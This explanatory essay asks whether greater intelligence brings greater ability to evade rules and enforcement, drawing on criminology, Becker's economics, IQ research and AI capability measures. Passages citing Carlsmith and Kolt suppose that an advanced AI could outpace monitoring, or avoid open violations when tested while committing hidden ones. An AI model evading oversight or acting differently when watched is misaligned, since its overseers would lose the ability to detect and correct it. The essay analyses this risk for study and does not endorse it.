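# Does greater intelligence mean a greater ability to evade rules and law enforcement?

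## What the claim says

Criminologists, economists and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers ask whether more intelligent agents are better at evading rules and law enforcement. An agent here is anything that acts in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a company, or software that plans and carries out tasks. Intelligence is roughly the ability to do well across many different mental tasks, though researchers define and measure it in several ways. Criminologists compare the test scores of people who offend and people who don't. Economists study how offenders choose between a gain and a risk. AI researchers ask whether laws and safeguards built for humans would still restrain a system that can outthink the humans in charge of them.

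The claim is that greater intelligence means a greater ability to break rules and get away with it. It is appealing because a clever offender can better foresee how an investigation will go. The wording is vague, though. "Means" could stand for "always brings" or only "usually goes with", and "get away with it" covers both the person nobody catches and the person who has found a lawful way round the rules.

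### Where the claim appears

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks how people might keep control of AI systems whose goals differ from their own, and compares the problem to hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. The employer can manage this by paying Bob for his work, keeping him out of the company bank account, and relying on social and legal pressure to deter him from stealing even where he could. But if Bob gets better at hacking, he may be able to get into the account when the employer thinks he can't, and if he gets better at avoiding detection, the threat of discovery deters him less. Carlsmith concludes that security, monitoring and enforcement have to keep pace with the abilities of the most advanced systems.

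Kolt (2026) similarly suggests in *Superintelligence and Law* that a superintelligent system (one that generally outperforms humans at mental tasks) might avoid open violations when tested on whether it obeys the law, while committing hidden ones that humans can't readily detect.

Bob gets better at hacking and hiding, but he doesn't become more intelligent in general. Carlsmith points out that a system could be very good at one kind of scientific research but poor at hacking or persuasion, and that it would then seem much less dangerous. So concluding that greater intelligence makes someone harder to catch requires assuming that general intelligence brings the particular skills needed for evasion. That assumption may well be right, but most of the disagreement is about it, and the example of Bob doesn't support it.

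### Three versions of the claim

The universal version is that more intelligence always brings more ability to evade. A single counterexample refutes it, and because the claim covers every possible case, the counterexample can be imaginary as long as it is coherent. One example is two employees, one far more intelligent than the other, whose employer deducts income tax before paying them. Neither can under-report that salary to the tax office, because neither of them reports it, so the extra intelligence doesn't help. The more intelligent employee might be able to persuade the payroll clerk to help, but the example can be revised to replace the clerk with a program that neither employee can reach. A defender of the claim would have to find another way to evade the tax after each such revision.

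The more modest, all-else-equal version is that a more intelligent agent is better able to evade when the rule, the enforcer and the agent's resources (money, position, helpers, tools and access) are the same. Comparing a clever poor person with a dull millionaire doesn't test this, because their resources differ. Evidence against it would be a series of comparisons between agents alike in everything but intelligence, in which the more intelligent ones escaped no more often when they tried. Such comparisons are hard to make among people. Researchers can't assign intelligence at random, and because intelligence helps people get money and position, holding those fixed also removes part of its effect. It is easier to give two AI models the same task, tools and supervision, although they usually differ in training as well as in intelligence.

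The observed version is that more intelligent agents do in fact evade more. Only data can refute it, and the data must measure the right quantity, because "evade more" can mean escaping punishment for more offences or for a larger share of them. Suppose one group commits 100 offences and escapes punishment for 80, while a more intelligent group of the same size commits 10 and escapes punishment for 9. The second group has evaded far less in total but slightly more often per offence (90% against 80%). Police records are also a problematic source, because they describe the offenders the police found, and the most successful evaders are the least likely to appear in them.

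If the universal version were true, the all-else-equal version would be true too. Neither would establish the observed version, because an agent that could evade rules may never try. The observed version could also be true while the all-else-equal version was false, for instance if intelligent people tend to be richer and avoid punishment because of their money rather than their intelligence. Carlsmith's reasoning about Bob depends only on the all-else-equal version, so a counterexample to the universal version does little to answer it.

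### Evasion and avoidance

Evasion means breaking a rule and escaping the penalty. A plumber who leaves a cash job off his tax return has evaded tax if nobody penalises him for it. Avoidance means escaping a rule's intended effect without breaking its wording. A small-company owner who legally takes part of her income as dividends instead of salary may pay less tax, and she can report the whole arrangement on her tax return.

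Tax specialists use "evade" more broadly. Tax Research UK, which estimates how much British tax goes unpaid, defines tax evasion as illegal non-payment or under-payment, usually through a false declaration or none at all, with legal penalties if the authorities catch the person. A plumber penalised for evading tax is still a tax evader under this definition. The narrower sense, in which he tried to evade tax and failed, is more useful for a question about the ability to evade.

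The British tax authority, HMRC, also separates the two. Its *Tax gaps* (2025) breaks down the gap between tax owed and tax paid by type of behaviour, and lists avoidance, evasion and the hidden economy separately. The list also includes error and failure to take reasonable care. Someone who makes an honest mistake on a return and never hears about it has broken a rule and escaped the penalty without needing any ability to do so.

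It isn't always clear at the time whether a scheme is evasion or avoidance. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) notes that British law has no definition of tax avoidance, that the term usually means keeping to the letter of the law while undermining its purpose, and that many attempts at it have turned out to be unlawful. Someone can therefore design a scheme that they honestly believe is avoidance but that turns out to break the law.

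Still, evasion and avoidance require different skills. Evasion depends on the authorities not discovering the breach, not being able to prove it, or not pursuing it. Successful avoidance can survive full disclosure because there is no breach to punish. An agent might be excellent at reading statutes and terrible at concealment, so evidence that intelligent people are good at lawful tax planning doesn't show that they are good at evasion.

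### Ability and inclination

Ability is what an agent could do if it tried, which differs from inclination, or what it tends to do. An experienced bookkeeper probably knows several ways to hide income from the tax office but may go a whole career without using one. A teenager who shoplifts every weekend and gets caught each time has plenty of inclination but not much ability.

Carlsmith separates ability from inclination in his discussion of safeguards. Some safeguards work on ability by controlling an agent's options, which limits what it could do even if it tried, as when a computer has no internet connection. Others work on inclination by controlling the agent's incentives, so that an option stays open but is a poor choice given what the agent wants.

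Legal theorists have long disagreed about where inclination comes from, and Kolt sets out two of the positions. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that to understand law, we should look at it as a "bad man" would, someone who cares only about the material consequences of breaking it. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that people in a well-functioning legal system take an "internal point of view". They treat the rules as standards for judging their own conduct and other people's, and so comply even when nobody is watching. A better chance of escape will lead Holmes's bad man to offend more, but it need not change how someone with Hart's attitude behaves.

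Ability and inclination are different, but they aren't independent. Carlsmith observes that if Bob learns to break into bank accounts, he becomes more likely to consider plans that involve doing so. Carlsmith makes the same point about power in general. Most people don't devote themselves to building a billion-dollar company, because the effort isn't worth it to them, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Their ordinary behaviour is a poor guide to what they would do if it were easier. This makes evasion harder to study, since a low rate of rule-breaking might reflect firm principles or merely a lack of good opportunities.

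### The enforcement chain

Between a breach and a penalty there are several steps. Someone has to detect the breach, then identify the offender, and then a court or an agency has to impose the penalty. If any step fails, the offender escapes. The chance of punishment is the product of the chances at each step, where each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

P(punishment) = P(detection) × P(identification) × P(penalty)

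In an invented example, the authorities detect 40% of breaches, identify the offender in 50% of those, and penalise 60% of the offenders they identify. The chance of punishment is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12, or 12%, so the chance of escape is 88%. If a more skilful offender halves the chance of detection and the other two rates stay the same, the chance of punishment falls to 6% and the chance of escape rises to 94%.

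| Out of 1,000 breaches | Ordinary offenders | Offenders who halve detection |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities detect the breach | 400 | 200 |
| They also identify the offender | 200 | 100 |
| They also impose a penalty | 120 | 60 |
| Offender escapes | 880 | 940 |

The skilful offender has halved the risk of punishment, from 12% to 6%, but this raises the chance of escape only from 88% to 94%. Even perfect concealment could add no more than 12 percentage points to the original 88%.

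When most offenders escape anyway, an escape is weak evidence of skill. Suppose skilful offenders go unpunished for 94% of their breaches and ordinary offenders for 88%, and each group commits half of all breaches. If a breach goes unpunished, the probability that the offender is skilful rises from 50% to about 52% (0.94 / (0.94 + 0.88)). A penalty is stronger evidence, because it lowers the probability to 33%. A long record is also more informative than a single escape. If the risk of punishment is independent for each breach, an ordinary offender has about a 28% chance of getting through ten breaches unpunished and a skilful one about 54%, so somebody who manages it has about a 66% probability of being skilful.

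Low odds of punishment also occur outside this example. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Noam Kolt, Nicholas Caputo and colleagues, notes that lawmakers developed most laws expecting only partial enforcement. Under strict enforcement, the same skill would help an offender much more. If each step toward punishment succeeded 95% of the time, an ordinary offender would escape only 14% of the time, while one who halved the chance of detection would escape 57% of the time. How much an offender gains from a given skill therefore depends heavily on who enforces the rule and how well.

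The skills that help someone evade the law also depend on the offence. Householders nearly always notice a burglary, so a burglar relies mostly on the authorities failing to identify him, and it helps to leave no fingerprints. That skill doesn't help a plumber who hides a cash job from the tax authorities. He relies mostly on nobody discovering the job, because anyone who does has usually identified him too.

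The economist Gary Becker put the chance of punishment at the centre of a theory of crime in an essay of 1968, reprinted as Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*. On his account a person commits an offence if the expected benefit, after allowing for the risk of punishment, exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in some other activity. The expected penalty is the probability of conviction times the size of the punishment. With a fine of £1,000, the ordinary offender in the example above faces an expected penalty of £120 and the skilful one £60. So a skill that barely shows in the escape rate can halve the deterrent, and the authorities would have to double the fine to restore it. (The product settles the matter only for someone indifferent to risk. Becker's model also allows for people who enjoy a gamble and people who dislike one.)

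Becker mentions intelligence once in setting out this model, in a list of reasons why the probability of conviction, the punishment and other circumstances are likely to differ between people. He then sets these differences aside and works with averages. But his model suggests that a very intelligent person might be unusually able to evade the law and also have unusually little reason to try. Offending becomes more attractive if intelligence lowers the probability of conviction, but less attractive if it raises what a person can earn lawfully. Becker also reckons that a prison sentence of a given length is generally a heavier loss to someone who could have earned more outside.

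## How intelligence is defined and measured

Whether very intelligent people are unusually good at evading the law depends partly on what "intelligent" means. Psychologists, AI theorists and the organisations that test AI systems use the word for different quantities. One definition can almost guarantee a link with evasion, while another leaves it an open question.

### g and IQ

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be quick at arithmetic and good at spotting patterns in shapes. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, g, accounts for these positive correlations. He looked for it using factor analysis, a statistical method that explains many observed scores by a few unobserved variables.

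In the simplest version, each test has a "loading", which is the correlation between its scores and g. If g is the only thing two tests have in common, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings. Suppose a researcher gives three tests to a large group and finds these correlations:

- vocabulary and arithmetic: 0.56
- vocabulary and pattern puzzles: 0.48
- arithmetic and pattern puzzles: 0.42

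Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles reproduce all three correlations, because multiplying two tests' loadings gives the correlation between them (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for vocabulary and arithmetic). The researcher can calculate the vocabulary loading directly as √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = 0.8. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the differences in people's scores that g accounts for, which here is 64% for vocabulary, 49% for arithmetic and 36% for puzzles. With real tests, the share is typically 40% to 50%.

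Three tests are too few to check the model, because three loadings can fit almost any three positive correlations. Four tests have six correlations but only four loadings, so the data can contradict the model. Even a good fit doesn't show what g is. It might reflect one property of the brain, or several separate abilities that different tests happen to share. Because g describes differences within a group, a psychologist could not extract it from one person's results.

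IQ scores estimate where a person stands on g. The French psychologist Alfred Binet developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, using 30 short tasks such as counting coins and remembering digits. IQ was originally a child's mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so a 10-year-old who performed like a typical 12-year-old had an IQ of 120 (Legg and Hutter, 2007, *Universal Intelligence*). That calculation never made sense for adults. Modern tests instead convert raw scores to a bell curve, usually with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. An IQ of 115 is one standard deviation above average and higher than about 84% of scores. An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average and higher than about 98%.

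An IQ is a person's position relative to a group, not an amount of intelligence, so someone with an IQ of 130 isn't 30% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100. If everybody got better at the tests by the same amount, test publishers would reset the average to 100 and nobody's IQ would change.

IQ scores rank people against each other, which makes them an awkward measure for a question about evasion. Whatever his rank, a burglar has to avoid leaving evidence that the local police can use, and how hard that is depends on the police. Another 40 points may add nothing if someone with an IQ of 90 can already do it, and they won't help if nobody can.

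### How far to trust a score

Legg and Hutter report that standard intelligence tests are among the most stable and reliable tests in psychology and predict academic performance well. Experts disagree more about whether the tests measure intelligence as a whole or only some kinds.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores due to real differences between people rather than chance, such as a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep. The typical error in one person's score is 15 × √(1 − reliability). For a long test with a reliability of 0.95, that is about 3.4 points, so a person's score will usually fall within 7 points of what they would average over many attempts. With a reliability of 0.7, the typical error is 8.2 points, and the score will usually fall within about 16 points of that average.

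Many studies of crime measure intelligence with only a short vocabulary test, because it is cheap and quick to add to a large survey. Random error in such a test makes the relationship between intelligence and offending look weaker than it is. If the true correlation between verbal ability and offending were −0.20, researchers using a test with a reliability of 0.7 would find a correlation of about −0.17, even if they measured offending perfectly.

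A larger concern is that vocabulary scores depend on schooling and on the language someone grew up speaking. The American psychologist David Wechsler added non-verbal problems to his tests because he thought earlier tests put some intelligent people at a disadvantage, including deaf people and those taking the test in a second language. A group of prisoners with low vocabulary scores might have lower general intelligence than other people, or might have missed more school. Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the shape that continues a pattern, depends much less on knowledge and is one of the tests that correlate most strongly with g.

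### A measure for any agent

Vocabulary tests and rankings among people are little use for comparing a person with a chess program. Legg and Hutter look for an absolute measure because one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude, and the range of machine performance keeps changing as technology improves. They informally define intelligence as a measure of an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

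To make this precise, they describe an agent that takes turns with an environment. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins, the player guesses the number of heads, and a correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so always guessing "one" earns twice as much on average as always guessing "two". If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice and change the guess.

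The full measure adds up an agent's performance across environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, a single number.
- π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
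- μ is an environment, a similar rule for the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could in principle calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to earn in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Simple environments have short programs.
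- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with an 11-bit program has half that.
- Σ means that all these weighted rewards are added together.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test.

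*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decision making across many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The objection has some force, because a preference for simple explanations is advice about what to believe, and it doesn't obviously follow that success in a simple environment should count for more. The weights also depend on the programming language, since a program may be shorter in one language than in another.

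The choice of weights can decide which of two agents is more intelligent. Suppose there are only three environments, with weights rounded for convenience:

| Environment | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting number sequences | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Trading goods | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Breaking rules undetected | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | 0.73 | 0.66 |

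Agent A's total is (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.73. Agent B's is (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.66. A is more intelligent by this measure, but B is a much better evader. B would also be more intelligent if rule-breaking had more than about 27% of the weight and the other two environments kept the same proportions. Under this definition, a less intelligent agent can therefore be a better evader, but the example doesn't show how common such agents are.

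Another difficulty is that V counts the reward an agent earns, not what it could have earned. Agent A might score 0.2 because it keeps breaking the rule and getting caught, or because it rarely breaks the rule. The score is the same in both cases, so it doesn't separate ability from inclination. Legg and Hutter accept that an agent might have no wish to use its intelligence, but they set that case aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. The distinction matters for law enforcement, because an agent that can evade the law but chooses not to might change its mind.

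Nobody can calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence score, because no general method finds the shortest program for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) explains that a computer can only approach the true value in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build. The measure is more useful for working out what a definition of intelligence implies than for ranking real people or AI systems.

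### Intelligence as efficient learning

Legg and Hutter's definition scores an agent on how well it performs, regardless of how it achieved that performance. The AI researcher François Chollet objects to treating performance as intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A fair comparison has to account for the range of tasks, how different they are from what the system has met before, what knowledge was built in, and how much experience it has had.

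Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. If two trainee accountants start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at spotting false invoices, one after 20 hours of practice and the other after 200, they have equal skill, but the faster learner is more intelligent by his definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer discussion of his proposal, quotes his distinction between intelligence as a process and skill as its output. It questions whether everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but treats efficient learning as one sign of it.

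The distinction matters for evasion because successful offenders may be experienced rather than quick to learn. A fraudster who has run the same scheme for 20 years could be very hard to catch without being a quick learner. If the authorities change their checks, that experience may stop helping, and the ability to learn would matter more. So Chollet's definition gives some reason to expect intelligence to help most when enforcement is new or changing, but only if the offender gets a chance to learn, which someone imprisoned after a first mistake may not.

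*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) turns this idea into a test for AI systems. It puts a system in an unfamiliar game-like environment and compares the number of actions the system takes to solve it with the number humans need. The action count is meant to reflect several downsides of acting, including risk, since each extra move in a dangerous environment is another chance to lose. Evasion is similar, because each failed attempt gives the enforcer another chance to catch the offender. But the test consists of puzzles and doesn't involve law enforcement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence, warns that tests of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

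### METR's time horizon

Two other measures of AI progress have become common. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses the "time horizon", which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to complete tasks at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs the AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. Suppose a model completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is two hours, and its 80% horizon is half an hour. These are the times the tasks take humans. AI systems usually finish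 the tasks they can do several times faster.

The 2025 paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

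METR has too few tasks that the best models can't do. To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but a later progress report by METR (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated. With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis affect the estimates more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models.

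The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a consistent error in the human times, as large as the normal spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 16 hours could be anything from about 7 to 37 hours. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast AI systems are improving than of exactly what a particular model can do.

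Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also don't mean equal increases in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

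METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR expects horizons to vary enormously between kinds of work, so a 16-hour horizon in software doesn't imply a 16-hour horizon in fraud. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents a broader set of METR evaluations. This set added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

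Some kinds of evasion probably depend on this sort of judgment. A person who hides money from an investigator has to guess what the investigator will find suspicious, and has no automatic way to check the guess in advance. Other kinds, such as covering up a computer intrusion, may be closer to the technical work that models already do well.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that have taken several benchmarks, so a good result on a hard benchmark counts for more. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

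Epoch compares the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to an IQ test, since both are meant to measure a broad ability that helps with many tasks. As with IQ, a score has meaning only in relation to other scores. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and a score of 130 is unrelated to a human IQ of 130. Unlike an IQ test, the ECI doesn't reset its average as models improve, so the best score can keep rising. In principle, a gain from 100 to 110 represents the same improvement as a gain from 140 to 150.

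Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and four ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, the time horizon is doubling about every four months, close to the recent pace reported by Newsroom America.

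A single score can hide an uneven set of abilities. On Epoch's separate scales for mathematics and software engineering, GPT-6 Astra, the overall leader, scored 170 and 164, while Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering with 167. A highly specialised model can get a low general score despite being excellent in its own field. Like agent B in the toy example, a model built for one kind of fraud might look unimpressive on the general index.

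High scores also don't guarantee good performance at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's operations. None, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The index is probably a worse guide to evasion than to office work, because evasion is less similar to what the benchmarks test.

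### Why none of these measures evasion

A test of evasion would need a rule, an enforcer trying to detect breaches, and a record of how often the agent escaped when it tried. IQ tests have none of these. They cover skills such as vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and spatial reasoning, and nobody tries to stop the person from answering. METR's tasks and most of Epoch's benchmarks also have a fixed goal and no opponent. METR looks for runs in which a model cheated, but it does this to keep cheating from distorting the time horizon.

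Epoch's separate cybersecurity index comes closer to measuring evasion, because hacking can help an agent evade controls. But an intruder also has to escape the penalty. The same person might get away with hacking a small business but be caught by a bank, so an evasion score would have to specify the enforcer as well as the agent.

A test can predict an activity it doesn't include. IQ tests help to predict school results, for example, even though they don't involve writing history essays. They might also predict evasion, but we would need data about evasion to know.

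### What each definition implies

Legg and Hutter's definition scores agents across a set of environments, including ones that reward undetected rule-breaking. Doing better in those raises an agent's score if its other results stay the same. But environments that take longer programs to describe get less weight. A realistic tax authority would take a very long program, so its weight would be tiny, and simple games of hiding and seeking would count for more. Two agents could therefore have almost identical scores and differ greatly in their ability to deceive a real tax inspector. It would take a further argument to show that greater intelligence, defined this way, necessarily means a greater ability to evade rules and law enforcement.

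If intelligence means g, a link with evasion is probable. Evasion often involves planning, remembering details and predicting what other people will do, and people with high test scores tend to be better at these things. If skill at evasion had a loading of 0.5 on g, an invented figure, people with an IQ of 130 would average one standard deviation above the mean at evasion. One of them, chosen at random, would be better at it than a randomly chosen person with an IQ of 100 about 79% of the time, so even a fairly strong link would leave many exceptions. With a loading of 0.3, the 79% would fall to about 67%.

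Intelligence as Chollet defines it doesn't determine how good someone already is at evasion, because a slow learner with years of practice may be better at it than a fast learner with none. His definition does suggest that, of two people with equal knowledge and experience, the more intelligent would need less practice to become good at evasion, provided that evasion is among the tasks the definition covers. METR's time horizon and Epoch's index don't measure skill at evasion either. They show that AI systems are getting better at a growing range of tasks, and some of that progress probably helps with evasion, but they don't show how much.

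## Intelligence, offending and arrest among people

Standard intelligence tests do not measure evasion, but criminologists have compared test scores with crime records for more than a century. On average, people with low scores have more arrests and convictions. Intelligent people may be better at avoiding arrest and conviction, or they may break the law less. To find out which, researchers need to know about offences that the police never traced to anyone, and they disagree partly because they have looked for this information in different ways.

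### Test scores and recorded crime

In the early twentieth century, many researchers thought that criminals were mostly people of very low intelligence. Wright's encyclopedia article *Intelligence and Crime* reports that 50 studies from 1910 to 1914 classed an average of 51% of delinquents in institutions as "feebleminded". But a hard enough test would class a high percentage of any group that way, so the studies needed a comparison group. In 1931 the American criminologist Edwin Sutherland compared adult offenders with army draftees, who were representative of the general population, and found almost identical IQs. He concluded that intelligence was not a "generally important cause of delinquency", and most criminologists agreed until the mid-1970s.

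Travis Hirschi and Michael Hindelang reopened the question in 1977 with a review of half a dozen well-known studies. They concluded that IQ predicted delinquency at least as strongly as race and social class, both prominent in theories of crime. From this and later research, Wright estimates that offenders score 8 to 10 IQ points lower than non-offenders on average, and that the correlation between IQ and criminal behaviour is about −0.20.

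Researchers disagree about whether a correlation of −0.20 is large. It means that IQ accounts for only 4% (−0.20 squared) of the differences between people in criminal behaviour, and some criminologists have therefore called the link negligible. Wright considers it moderately strong because many other familiar predictors do no better. In one study he cites, the correlation with crime was 0.40 for having delinquent friends but only −0.13 for full-time employment. Given the gap in IQ points, a randomly chosen offender would score below a randomly chosen non-offender about 65% to 68% of the time, if scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the usual spread.

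The average also combines very different offenders. *Evaluating and reformulating the developmental taxonomic theory of antisocial behaviour*, a review of research on antisocial children, describes early work in which delinquents scored 8 IQ points lower than other children. Those who began in childhood and persisted scored 17 points lower, while those who were delinquent only as teenagers scored 1 point lower. So a study that includes many teenagers who shoplift for only a year may find hardly any relationship between intelligence and offending.

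Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, compared the verbal, mathematical and spatial test scores of Finnish men born in 1987 with nine measures of offending from official records. Offending fell as scores rose, mostly in a straight line, with some curvature at the very lowest and very highest scores. Thompson (2015), in *Dull minds and criminal acts*, gives the sample as 21,513 men and quotes the paper's main comparison, in which men in the bottom three of nine score categories were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction by age 21 as men in the top three.

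The straight-line relationship between intelligence and convictions counts against the old theory of the feebleminded criminal. If only very low intelligence led to crime, the conviction rate would be high at the bottom of the scale and roughly flat everywhere else. Instead, men with above-average scores had fewer convictions than men with average ones. The men with the very lowest scores did not have quite the most convictions, which Thompson suggests may be because carers supervise some of them. Recorded crime rose slightly at the top of the scale, but too little to support a firm conclusion. Thompson thinks the nine-point scoring may account for the curvature at both ends.

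The sample was also less complete than the phrase "total birth cohort" suggests. The men took the tests during military service, so, as a commenter on Thompson's post notes, the sample excludes men who were exempt, chose civilian service or dropped out in the first two weeks. The excluded men probably included some of the most troubled and some who would have scored lowest.

Swedish researchers found the same pattern among men at particularly high risk of offending (Örebro University, *Why some avoid crime despite troubled childhoods*, 2025). They followed nearly 500,000 men born between 1958 and 1992, each of whom had a parent with a criminal conviction. Those with higher cognitive ability at conscription were less likely to be convicted themselves, as in the general population. A high resting heart rate also went with fewer convictions, but comparisons between siblings showed that this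 was mainly because of genes or surroundings they share. The university says this only of heart rate, which implies that the link with cognitive ability held up better within families.

This fits earlier studies cited in *A prospective replication of the protective effects of IQ*, which support the idea that, among people at high risk, those who stay out of serious crime have the highest IQs.

### Intelligence compared with patience

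Economists expect patience to matter for crime as well, because an offender gets the benefit at once and any punishment later. "Time discounting" is how much less people value something because they have to wait for it. Someone who discounts heavily has little reason to worry about a prison sentence that might begin next year.

Åkerlund, Golsteyn and colleagues (2014), in *Time Preferences and Criminal Behavior*, compared how well discounting and intelligence predict crime. In 1966, 13-year-olds across the Stockholm area said whether they would rather have the equivalent of 900 kronor now or 9,000 in five years. A child who valued the two options equally would be discounting at about 58% a year, the rate at which 900 kronor grows to roughly 9,000 in five years. The children also took a spatial test in which they folded 40 figures in their heads.

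The researchers then linked 6,749 of the boys to crime registers and found that 29.1% were convicted of a crime between the ages of 15 and 31. After allowing for intelligence and family background, boys who were certain they would wait for the larger sum were 9.3 percentage points less likely to have a conviction than boys who were certain they would take the money now. On a common scale, discounting was about a third as strongly linked to crime as intelligence was. *Time Discounting and Criminal Behavior* (2016), the journal version, gives the same comparison.

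This probably understates how much patience matters, because a single question about imaginary money is likely to contain much more random error than a 40-item test. The two traits seem to predict crime largely separately, since leaving intelligence out of the analysis changed the results for impatience only modestly. Impatience also predicted convictions more strongly among men with below-average intelligence.

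### Fewer offences or fewer arrests

Stewart-Williams, in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, describes the Finnish results and calls IQ one of the strongest predictors of criminal behaviour. But the Finnish researchers counted crimes in official records, so their data don't establish the title's claim. The records would look much the same if intelligent men offended just as often but were caught less often.

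An invented example shows how the two explanations combine. Suppose that among 1,000 people with lower test scores, 20% offend and the police arrest 30% of those offenders. Among 1,000 people with higher scores, 10% offend and the police arrest 20% of those offenders.

| | Lower-scoring group | Higher-scoring group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Offenders | 200 | 100 | 2 |
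| Share of offenders arrested | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Arrests | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Offenders who escape arrest | 140 | 80 | 1.75 |

The lower-scoring group has three times as many arrests because it has twice as many offenders, and those offenders are 1.5 times as likely to be arrested. Higher-scoring offenders are better at escaping, since 80% of them avoid arrest compared with 70% of lower-scoring offenders. But most of the gap in arrests exists because fewer higher-scoring people offend.

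Someone who had only the arrest records couldn't work out from the 60 and 20 arrests how many people in each group offended or what share of them the police arrested. The same numbers would appear if 20% of each group offended and the police arrested 30% of one group's offenders and 10% of the other's. They would also appear if 30% of one group and 10% of the other offended, and the police arrested 20% of the offenders in each.

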